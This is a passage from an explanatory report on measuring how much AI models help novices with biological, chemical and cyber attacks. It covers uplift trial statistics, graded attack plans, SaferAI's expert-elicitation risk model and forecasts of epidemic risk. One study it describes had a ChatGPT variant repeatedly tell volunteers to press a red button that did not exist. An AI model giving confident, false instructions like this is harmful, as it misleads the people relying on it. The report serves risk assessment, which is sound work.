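where z₁ depends on the significance test and z₂ on the desired power. For the usual 5% test and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had 76 and 77. They tested only for improvement, which lowers the requirement to about 340, still more than four times what they had. Their result therefore cannot exclude a doubling, and the interval for the core sequence confirms this because it extends to 2.62.

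Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than any of them expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise that rate to about 12%.

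The number of people needed depends heavily on the starting rate and on how large an effect the testers want to detect:

| Change in success rate | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 710 |
| 5% to 25% | 46 | 76 |
| 20% to 40% | 78 | 130 |

In threat modelling, a limiting step is often one at which few people succeed. Such a step has the most room for uplift, but a trial also needs the most people to detect uplift there. Testers can break the step into smaller parts and measure how far people get, as Hong and colleagues did. But an assessor can use those results to judge final success only if people who get further are also more likely to finish.

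Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should aim for 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They suggest planning around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. Detecting an increase from 5% to 25% requires about 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of Hong's trial, so the trial was large enough by that standard. Whether a fivefold threshold is right depends on the threat model, since in some cases a doubling would add a great deal of harm.

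Vaccaro and colleagues also want testers to stop reporting "no significant difference" as if it showed safety. Testers would instead name in advance the largest uplift they consider acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. For the core tasks, Hong's results rule out a tripling but not a doubling, so whether the trial could support a claim of safety depends on the limit chosen.

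Experts disagree about how strictly to guard against false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections when testers measure many outcomes, because strict ones can hide real risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, ten times stricter than usual. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% with 80% power would then require more people, about 730 per group. The stricter rule suits a scientific claim that others will build on. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards can reasonably act on weaker evidence, particularly if the safeguards are cheap and the possible harm is large.

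### A computer-based trial with a much larger effect

Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Novices with models could use several of them at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

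The paper labels that interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase, which is still a large effect. Novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them on SecureBio's virology test. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with models and 10% without.

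Assisted novices also beat human experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes this result less impressive. On several benchmarks, the models alone did better than novices using them. In molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some presumably rejected correct ones. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A model's own score is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what people can do with it.

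The one benchmark with no uplift was a long virology task. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for this task. They suggest that this removed the need to find the right source, where a model might have helped most. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests.

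The trial has a weakness that isn't apparent from the number 57. Six of the eight benchmarks consisted of written or multiple-choice questions, all answered by the ten people who alternated between conditions. Because each of them answered many questions, the trial provides plenty of data about those ten people but much less about how other novices would do.

### How both results can hold

The two trials used models of the same generation, so better models do not explain the larger effect in Zhang's trial. Chance could explain part of the difference. But the upper end of Hong's estimate for a typical laboratory task was 2.62-fold, well below the roughly 3.5-fold rise in Zhang's trial, which suggests that the trials measured different things.

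The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so a model that triples the chance of knowing what to do also triples the chance of success, however poor the person's manual skills are. The difficulty of physical work therefore doesn't explain by itself why a large gain in knowledge would disappear. That can happen only if people already had another way to get the knowledge, the model's advice on the actual task was worse than its answers to test questions, or the missing knowledge was of a different kind.

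Hong's results are consistent with all three explanations. People without models could watch videos and try again as often as they liked for eight weeks, and more than half of them learned to grow cells. The models often made mistakes about the materials for assembling DNA. Some of the skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to learn from text. By contrast, people with only the internet answered about 5% of Zhang's questions correctly, which left a lot of room for improvement.

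So models from mid-2025 could greatly improve novices' answers to difficult questions while helping them much less in the laboratory. An assessor should use the trial closest to the step in the threat model. Zhang's trial is the better guide for working out what to do from scattered information, and Hong's is better for hands-on work.

### Trials that grade written plans

Testers can also ask people to write a plan for an attack and have experts judge whether it would work. Gupta and colleagues summarise two early examples. In 2024, RAND compared 15 teams planning biological attacks, some with the internet and language models available in the summer of 2023, and others with the internet alone. It found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after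 correction for the number of comparisons. These studies showed that such trials were possible, but they provide little evidence about current models, and RAND's comparison of 15 teams could have missed a large effect.

Amazon's trial was much bigger, with 527 participants who had no expert training. According to Gupta and colleagues, they wrote plans for a fictional attacker with a fixed budget, target and weapon. For each of the four kinds of weapon, one group wrote a plan with the model in a six-hour session and another wrote one with ordinary internet search. A third group wrote a plan without the model and returned on a second day to revise it with the model. Four to six experts graded each plan. Some assessed the science and others the practical side, including whether the security services would stop the attack.

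This design separates help with a new plan from help with revising one. A person who cannot begin needs different help from one whose plan has a mistake. In at least one of the four domains, the two effects were significant and went in opposite directions, so a trial of only one kind of help would have been misleading.

However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day includes the effect of four more hours of work. A person might find mistakes just by rereading the plan the next morning. To isolate the model's contribution to revision, Amazon would have needed another group that revised its plans using only internet search.

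The model passed Amazon's test for expert-level instruction in all four domains, but the test was easy to pass because only 10% of the model-assisted plans had to be rated equal to expert teaching or better. Experts gave that rating to 69% of the plans for chemical weapons, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological.

Material uplift had a stricter definition. The improvement on at least one of the experts' scales had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the scale, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. The 10% minimum prevents a trivial difference from counting as material just because the trial was very large. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised plans.

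Gupta and colleagues report material uplift only for radiological weapons, but their written results describe a significant gain in that domain only for new plans. Their recommendations also call for investigating why the model helped people create plans, and do not mention revision. By that account, the finding meets half of the definition of material uplift. It may still be a good reason for caution, but "material uplift for new plans" would be a clearer description.

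The full rule can also miss real uplift because it requires both comparisons to pass. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, the trial would detect both effects only 64% of the time. Because an attacker needs only one kind of help, a developer that wants to avoid false reassurance should report results for new and revised plans separately and investigate if either one passes.

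Amazon also tested whether the plans were reliable enough to be dangerous by comparing the experts' estimates of success with the record of past plots. Few recorded radiological plots had reached the point of use, so the threshold for delivering a radiological weapon was only 7%, compared with 55% for a chemical one. The model-assisted radiological plans exceeded their threshold with an estimate of 23%, while the chemical plans fell below theirs with 11%. This test does not measure uplift, because it compares the assisted plans with past plots and not with the plans people wrote without the model.

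### Benchmarks, plans and physical work

The three kinds of evidence differ in how much of the work they include.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether a model answers correctly by itself | Whether a person would ask the right question, trust the answer and be able to use it |
| Graded plan | Whether experts think a person's plan would work | Whether that person could carry it out |
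| Physical task | Whether a person completes the work | Anything the testers supplied, simplified or skipped |

Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model, and they help evaluators decide which models need a human trial. A low score provides some reassurance, though novices using a model can outperform the model alone. A high score is a reason to test further, but it can't establish uplift by itself.

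Grades for plans depend on the graders' opinions, which differed widely in Amazon's trial. For biological plans written with the model, the scientific experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while the practical experts put it at 25%. Some difference is natural because the two groups considered different obstacles, but both were estimating the chance that the whole plan would work, and no one can carry out the plans to see who was right. Comparing grades between groups of participants is safer than treating the grades as real probabilities, because a grader who is too pessimistic about every plan may still rank the plans correctly.

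Physical trials provide the strongest evidence about hands-on skill, but they are slow and narrow. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the necessary materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. Success would therefore not have shown that a novice could manage alone. Failure is also limited evidence, because a determined attacker might work for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

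Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift trials should give up on statistical significance as their main goal, because people differ too much and trials will usually be too small. Instead, they want testers to record in detail how the model helped or misled each person. In an early version of their study, a form of ChatGPT that took video and audio repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed that problem. But estimating expected harm requires knowing how much a model raises the chance of success, and an assessor cannot work out from a collection of observations whether the increase is 10% or 300%. A trial works best when it is large enough to estimate the effect and its records are detailed enough to explain it.

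### What trials cannot test

No ethical trial can ask people to carry out a real attack, so testers have to use safe substitute tasks and argue that success at these predicts success at the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones, and requiring the prediction to explain more than 25% of the variation in results. This would be better than assuming the tasks are alike, but it could still leave most of the variation unexplained. Testers also can't directly check whether performance on the safe tasks predicts performance on the dangerous one.

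A trial also provides little evidence about real attackers, because its volunteers work legally, in a safe place, for pay. An attacker works in secret, may fear arrest, and may care far more about succeeding. These differences could make the real uplift larger or smaller. A trial cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, or whether a more helpful model would lead more people to try.

Average results can also hide large effects on the few people who matter most. If a model adds nothing for 99 novices but makes one capable of serious harm, a trial with 100 people in each group would probably find no significant difference. In a threat model about a single rare and determined attacker, that one person may account for all of the risk. Recruiting more capable novices, or giving participants more time and coaching, would make such a case easier to detect.

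Trials also go out of date. The laboratory and computer-based trials used models from mid-2025, the Los Alamos pilot used an older one, and Gupta and colleagues do not name the model they tested. None of these results can show that a model from 2026 gives novices little help in a laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues found that 2026 models give better advice, which is a reason to expect them to help novices more.

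Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that, between human trials, testers predict uplift from benchmark scores. Testers would use past trials to estimate how much uplift changes as each score rises, apply that estimate to a new model, and run another trial if the predicted uplift crossed a set limit. But there are few trials to base the estimate on so far, and they used different tasks, participants and measures of success. A prediction would also be least reliable when developers most need it, for a model much better than any in the earlier trials.

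## Turning a measured gain into a change in risk

To turn a trial's result into expected harm, an assessor has to estimate how many more people could carry out the attack, how often they would try, and how much damage each success would do. These estimates come from crime data, expert judgment or stated assumptions.

### How many more people become capable

Suppose that 10,000 people want to carry out an attack, and that their skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Only those above a certain bar can succeed. A model lowers the bar by a quarter of a standard deviation. (In a normal distribution, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The table shows the result for four invented bar heights.

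| Bar, in standard deviations above average skill | Capable without the model | Capable with the model | Extra people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,590 | 2,270 | 680 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 228 | 401 | 173 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 29.8 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 2.8 |

The proportional gain is largest where capable people are rarest, because a normal distribution thins out increasingly fast towards its tail. When the bar is high, more people are just below it than above it. Lowering a bar that is z standard deviations above the average by a small amount d multiplies the number of capable people by roughly e^(z × d). With d = 0.25, the multiplier is about 2.1 for a bar at 3 standard deviations and 2.7 for a bar at 4.

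The number of extra people follows the opposite pattern, and the harm per attack determines which measure matters more. An extra 680 fraudsters are a serious problem for a common fraud, but for an attack that could kill thousands, even an average increase of 0.57 capable people matters. Without the model, the group has an average of 0.32 capable people, so it usually has none. The model raises the chance that it has at least one from 27% to 59%.

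An assessor can express a trial result as a shift of this kind. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 12% of novices produced the harmless virus without models and 18% did with them. If skill is normally distributed, that gap corresponds to lowering the bar by about 0.26 standard deviations, though the difference may have been due to chance. But applying the same shift to a bar at 4 standard deviations assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model helps an exceptionally skilled person as much as it helps a typical novice.

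The shape of the tail matters just as much. If the number of people above the bar fell tenfold with each standard deviation of skill, lowering the bar by a quarter of a standard deviation would multiply the number of capable people by 1.8 wherever the bar stood. If the number were instead inversely proportional to the cube of the bar's height, the ratio would be 2.4 at a bar of 1 and 1.2 at a bar of 4, which reverses the pattern in the table. Nobody has measured the skill of would-be attackers well enough to choose between these shapes, especially at the extreme, where there are hardly any people to measure.

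Skill and motive may also be correlated, either positively or negatively. Suppose an attack requires skill 3 standard deviations above the general population's average. If would-be attackers are on average half a standard deviation less skilled than other people, the model raises the number who are capable from 2.3 to 5.8. If they are half a standard deviation more skilled, the number rises from 62 to 122. The ratio is larger in the first case, 2.5 against 2.0, but the second case adds about 60 capable attackers, compared with three or four in the first.

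### From success rates to expected harm

In the five-step fraud described earlier, persuasion was the limiting step and about 1.5% of attempts succeeded. If fraudsters make 200 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $1 million, expected harm is about $3 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate of persuasion raises expected harm to $6 million a year.

This calculation holds the number of attempts at 200. In practice, a fraud that succeeds twice as often is more attractive to commit, and banks may notice the losses. The table shows several possible responses, again with invented figures.

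| Response to the model | Attempts per year | Average success rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 200 | 3.0% | $6.0 million |
| The same fraudsters try 50% more often | 300 | 3.0% | $9.1 million |
| Newcomers, half as successful, make 100 more attempts | 300 | 2.5% | $7.6 million |
| Fraudsters stop once they have earned as much as before | 100 | 3.0% | $3.0 million |
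| Attempts rise by 50%, but only 50% of payments now pass the bank's checks, down from 70% | 300 | 2.2% | $6.5 million |

The same measured gain in persuasion could therefore add no harm or triple it. In the row with newcomers, an assessor could easily overstate the harm by applying the experienced fraudsters' success rate to all 300 attempts. People who have only just become capable of the fraud will usually be worse at it than those who were capable before.

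### SaferAI's six-stage method

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for making such estimates in December 2025, together with a first application to cyber crime. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the method has six stages:

1. Choose the scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into four factors (attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and harm per success), and the chance of success into steps.
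3. Estimate every factor for a baseline in which attackers get negligible help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers, including the experts' uncertainty, into a range of possible annual harm.

For the cyber application, Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and represented a model's ability by the hardest task it could complete. They ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team had needed. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so they combined four rankings made by a language model and had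 a human expert check part of the result.

The fifth stage relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgments where data are lacking. Nuclear safety regulators use it too. SaferAI approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and gave a second set of estimates. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts did not have to agree.

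This is slow work because even a single scenario, ransomware against a small business, had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to answer 50 questions per round. To reduce the load, the team skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, since these had little room to improve. For the full set of nine scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different cyber security experts.

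Finally, the team put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a set of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each depend on the quantities that feed into it. Changing the benchmark score changes the estimates of the chance of success at each linked step, the number of attackers, and the damage they do. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every factor from the range the experts considered plausible, multiplies the values to get annual harm, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible harm as well as an average.

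Simulation avoids two errors that come from simply multiplying best guesses. An expert's best guess is usually the most likely value, which can be far from the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution with the average

μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert thinks a gang will most likely make 20 attempts, but might make as few as 10 or as many as 120, the average is 35.

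The other error is to treat the factors as unrelated. Suppose fraudsters make 200 attempts and succeed 1.5% of the time without a model's help, and the model is equally likely to leave both figures unchanged or to double them. Expected harm is about $7.6 million. Calculating it from the average number of attempts and the average success rate gives only $6.8 million, because this ignores that the high values occur together. Murray and colleagues preserve some of this connection by taking all the values in each simulated case from the same expert, since someone who expects AI to help attackers a great deal will tend to give high answers throughout.

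### Which risks rose in the nine cyber scenarios

The earlier finding that AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios can't be generalised to cyber crime as a whole, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also assumed that every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully and has got around any safeguards. If a model multiplied the harm from each user by 1.8, but only 40% of attackers used it and the rest carried on as before, total harm would rise by a factor of only 1.32.

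Phishing by amateurs had the largest rise in total risk. The simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. The number of attacks rose most in this scenario and in one where attackers with modest skills buy stolen login details and steal a company's data. In the data theft scenario, the chance that an attack succeeds did not rise, so the added risk came from the other factors.

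Total risk fell in two scenarios. In ransomware against large companies, attacks became more likely to succeed, but the simulated experts expected AI to reduce the size of the ransom. In espionage by the most capable states, the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm per success all fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of late 2025 could mislead skilled operators and interfere with established methods.

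This is possible, but Murray and colleagues give a second explanation, which suggests the fall is partly an artefact. The plausible range for the baseline was often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, while the language model tended to give a narrower and more even range for the case with AI. For the gang above, the baseline has a low of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a high of 120. If the estimates with AI are 15, 22 and 30, the most likely value rises by 10%, but the average drops from 35 to 22. Small declines in several factors then compound.

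The team paired some scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. For ransomware, the number of attackers targeting small businesses rose, while the number targeting large ones hardly changed. For attacks on infrastructure, more attackers went after large facilities, but successful attacks still increased more at small ones. Among the steps of an attack, getting into the network, running malicious code and carrying out the final damage gained the most overall, though the gains varied widely between scenarios.

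Ransomware against small businesses was the only scenario with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In the most extreme case, the human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, but they could also be too high, since nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

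The human estimates also had problems. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline they had been told to start from. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts should generally have been less certain when their answers were far from the group's average, and some were, but others' certainty had almost no relationship to that distance. The human estimate of total risk was also so skewed that its average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, which means a small number of extreme cases accounted for much of the expected harm.

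The "current AI" in these results means a model that could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a model that could complete every task in both benchmarks, and found it significantly higher. By July 2026, leading models scored about 93% on Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues had excluded it from their analysis for that reason. Once models can complete every task, the method can no longer distinguish a model that barely does so from one that is far more capable.

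### How experts read the same benchmark differently

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered a single step in detail. In its scenario, a criminal group had tricked its way into a large American company and now had to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve.

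On average, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The experts worked in two separate groups. For the easiest task, almost everyone's final answer was between 25% and 30%, but the groups disagreed about the fourth, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours. The final answers in one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both answers in the other were 33%.

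The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical ability, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought that competition tasks were too neat, since real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to build an effective system around a language model. One member of this group said they could not have solved the fourth task in four hours, but estimated the criminals' chance at only 33%.

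If nothing else in the attack changed, the first group's answers would imply that this step multiplies expected harm by about 2.3, and the second group's by 1.3. Each group heard only its own side of the argument during the discussion, which widened the gap between the groups' average answers for the fourth task from 18 to 25 percentage points. Most of that change came from one person in the first group, who moved from 40% to 55%.

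Seven experts answered for every task, but Murray and colleagues excluded two because they misunderstood the question. The other five had 15 minutes per task. Several said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty nudged them to raise their estimate each time. Others asked how well the company was defended and whether the model could solve a task every time or just once. Because there were so few experts and so many ways to read the question, the range of answers is a better guide to current knowledge than the average.

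The second group's objection also applies to the larger study. A score on one or two benchmarks may be weak evidence of how much a model helps with a step in a real attack. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, a limitation Murray and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for phishing by amateurs, the scenario with the largest rise in risk, because deception is the central skill in phishing and the benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of it.

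Critics have proposed a simpler alternative: describe a new model to experts in full and ask them directly how much annual damage they expect. The experts could then account for profitable attacks attracting more attackers and for defenders spending more after heavy losses. A fixed chain of multiplied factors handles such reactions poorly. If experts agree about each small question but disagree about the total, they may also disagree about how to combine the answers, which the small questions don't reveal.

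SaferAI's researchers accept that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main weakness, and plan to add evidence from simulated networks and real incidents. They still prefer narrow questions because experts find them easier to answer and are more likely to be thinking of the same situation. A single total would also not show which step or factor is responsible for the risk, so it would be less useful for deciding what to defend. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and check them against each other, but have not yet done so. The comparison would be worthwhile because neither side has shown that its approach predicts actual losses better.

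In the meantime, an assessor can rely less on benchmarks by measuring the step directly. The pilot's recommendation was that researchers run uplift studies and build tests closer to real attacks, because more competition tasks would not settle the disagreement between the two groups.

### Why there is a figure for cyber crime and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same basic formula to both fields in July 2026. Their estimate of $67.9 billion a year in added cyber harm starts from a published estimate that cyber crime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. The $500 billion figure combines surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with global spending on cyber security, and its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but that total excludes most losses outside the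 United States and all unreported losses.

The added harm is proportional to the starting figure, so the interval around that figure alone means the $67.9 billion could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for each so that the combined harm matched the total. They therefore assumed the division, including the large share from crimes by low-skilled attackers. They did not run a simulation to show how uncertainty in each value affects the result.

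Researchers can still check the cyber estimate, because attacks happen constantly, victims and insurers record losses, and testers can run a model through a simulated network from beginning to end. If losses do not rise as the estimate implies, researchers can correct it.

In biology, Anterola and colleagues assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm per success, and concluded that they could not reliably estimate the chance of success either. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. No one has observed a modern attack succeed from start to finish, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three quantities, but there are no events to check their estimates against.

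They also looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network. It had to cover the whole chain of steps, leave room for better models to score higher, and have support from more than one organisation. They found none that met all three conditions. Scores on tests of planning and background knowledge are already close to the maximum, so these tests cannot measure further gains. Virology troubleshooting tests still leave room for higher scores but cover only one stage.

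Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole chain. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the reported figures have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. A protocol score twice as high also doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker is twice as likely to succeed.

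Researchers lack expert estimates for each stage, with stated uncertainty and a clear baseline, particularly for the physical stages where most attackers would probably fail. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this, with SaferAI responsible for the risk modelling. Such estimates would make disagreements easier to find, but researchers still could not test the estimates against real attacks.

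### Forecasts of biological risk

Some researchers have estimated how biological risk would change if a model had a particular effect. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also enables them to plan a worrying attack. Using historical cases, expert judgment and comparison with similar events, it estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by an attacker acting alone might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

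That rise amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the 0.85-point increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the assumed size of the epidemic. The estimate also depends on a large effect that no published trial has found. An assessor would need evidence about both the laboratory work and the planning before using the estimate for an actual model.

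The largest survey on the question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test.

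Most of the experts thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, five times their starting figure.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that this literal reading is too simple. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who were questioned in connection with Active Site's trial while it was still under way. AI had already passed the virology test by then, but their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the respondents were different and the definition now included outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion. Still, the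 result gives some reason to think that experts asked about a future test score imagine a more dangerous world than the one that exists when a model reaches that score.

Three months after this first round, 65 of the forecasters saw the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was modest even though the results surprised most of the group, which suggests that many of them did not see novices' laboratory skills as the main source of the risk, or thought that newer models would soon do better.

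Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would forecast if a repeat of the trial with newer models had a different result. The median forecast rose to 0.7% if 25% of novices with models and 5% of those without completed the core tasks. It rose to 1.3% if 50% of participants completed them, and was 0.3% if only 5% did.

So a fivefold gain in skill roughly doubled the forecast risk. This would happen if about a third of the risk were proportional to novices' success and the rest did not depend on it. A fivefold rise in that third would multiply the total by 2.3, and a tenfold rise would multiply it by 4, close to the forecasters' answers. The other two-thirds could include laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, both of which the survey counted. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the calculation shows why an assessor should not multiply the whole risk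 by the uplift found in a trial of novices.

The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Some of that narrowing may reflect forecasters moving towards the group rather than better knowledge.

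Subject expertise did not guarantee accuracy either. The median virologist predicted that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, which was much closer to the trial's results. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, this is a reason to include experienced forecasters as well as subject experts in an elicitation.

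Forecasts of biological risk can also depend on safeguards. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

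In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a set of forecasts by a group of leading AI models. The models forecast biological and cyber risk, and how each would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Because the forecasts are updated weekly, they could show within days how a new AI release affects them. But the models search the web for evidence, so they may find and repeat the human forecasts, and agreement between the two would then be weak confirmation.

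The institute's most recent human survey, from May and June 2026, covers harm from AI more broadly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts estimated a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of any kind by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. These are totals over several years and all causes, so an assessor can't compare them with the annual figures for epidemics.

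To convert any of these forecasts into expected harm, an assessor also needs an estimate of how bad the event would be. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. If such an epidemic killed 1.4 million people on average, as the estimate for lone attackers implies, the same rise would mean about 17,000.

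## Deciding whether the change is large enough to matter

Once assessors have estimated the added harm, they compare it with an action level. The level should be in the same unit as the estimate, such as dollars or deaths a year, because percentages can mislead. A 40% rise in the harm from the invented fraud adds $1.2 million a year, while a 2% rise in the $500 billion that cyber crime may cost each year adds $10 billion.

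### Setting an action level

An assessor can set the level by deciding how much added harm is acceptable, or by working out when prevention is worth its cost.

The law gives a partial answer about what risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These thresholds specify a severity but no probability, so an assessor still has to decide what probability is too high. An incident that would kill 60 people exceeds the death threshold whether its chance of happening each year is one in two (30 expected deaths a year) or one in 10,000 (0.006 expected deaths a year).

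For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year in added expected harm as a reference point. They warn that this differs from the legal figure because they add up a year of attacks, many of them small. Their estimate of $67.9 billion is far above the reference point, as is the low end of its range, about $14 billion. For a model open to the public, the added harm is therefore clearly large enough to matter, provided their other assumptions are roughly right.

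For a model restricted to vetted customers, the answer depends on those assumptions. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public model to keep added harm below $1 billion. They do not claim that any existing system achieves this.

The other approach starts from a specific response. Suppose the developer of a model that helps fraudsters could add a safeguard that costs $2 million a year, including the value lost to legitimate users, and prevents 80% of the added harm. The safeguard is worth its cost once added harm exceeds $2.5 million a year, because 80% of $2.5 million is $2 million. A warning message that costs $50,000 and prevents 10% of the added harm would have an action level of $500,000. A developer may therefore need a separate action level for each response.

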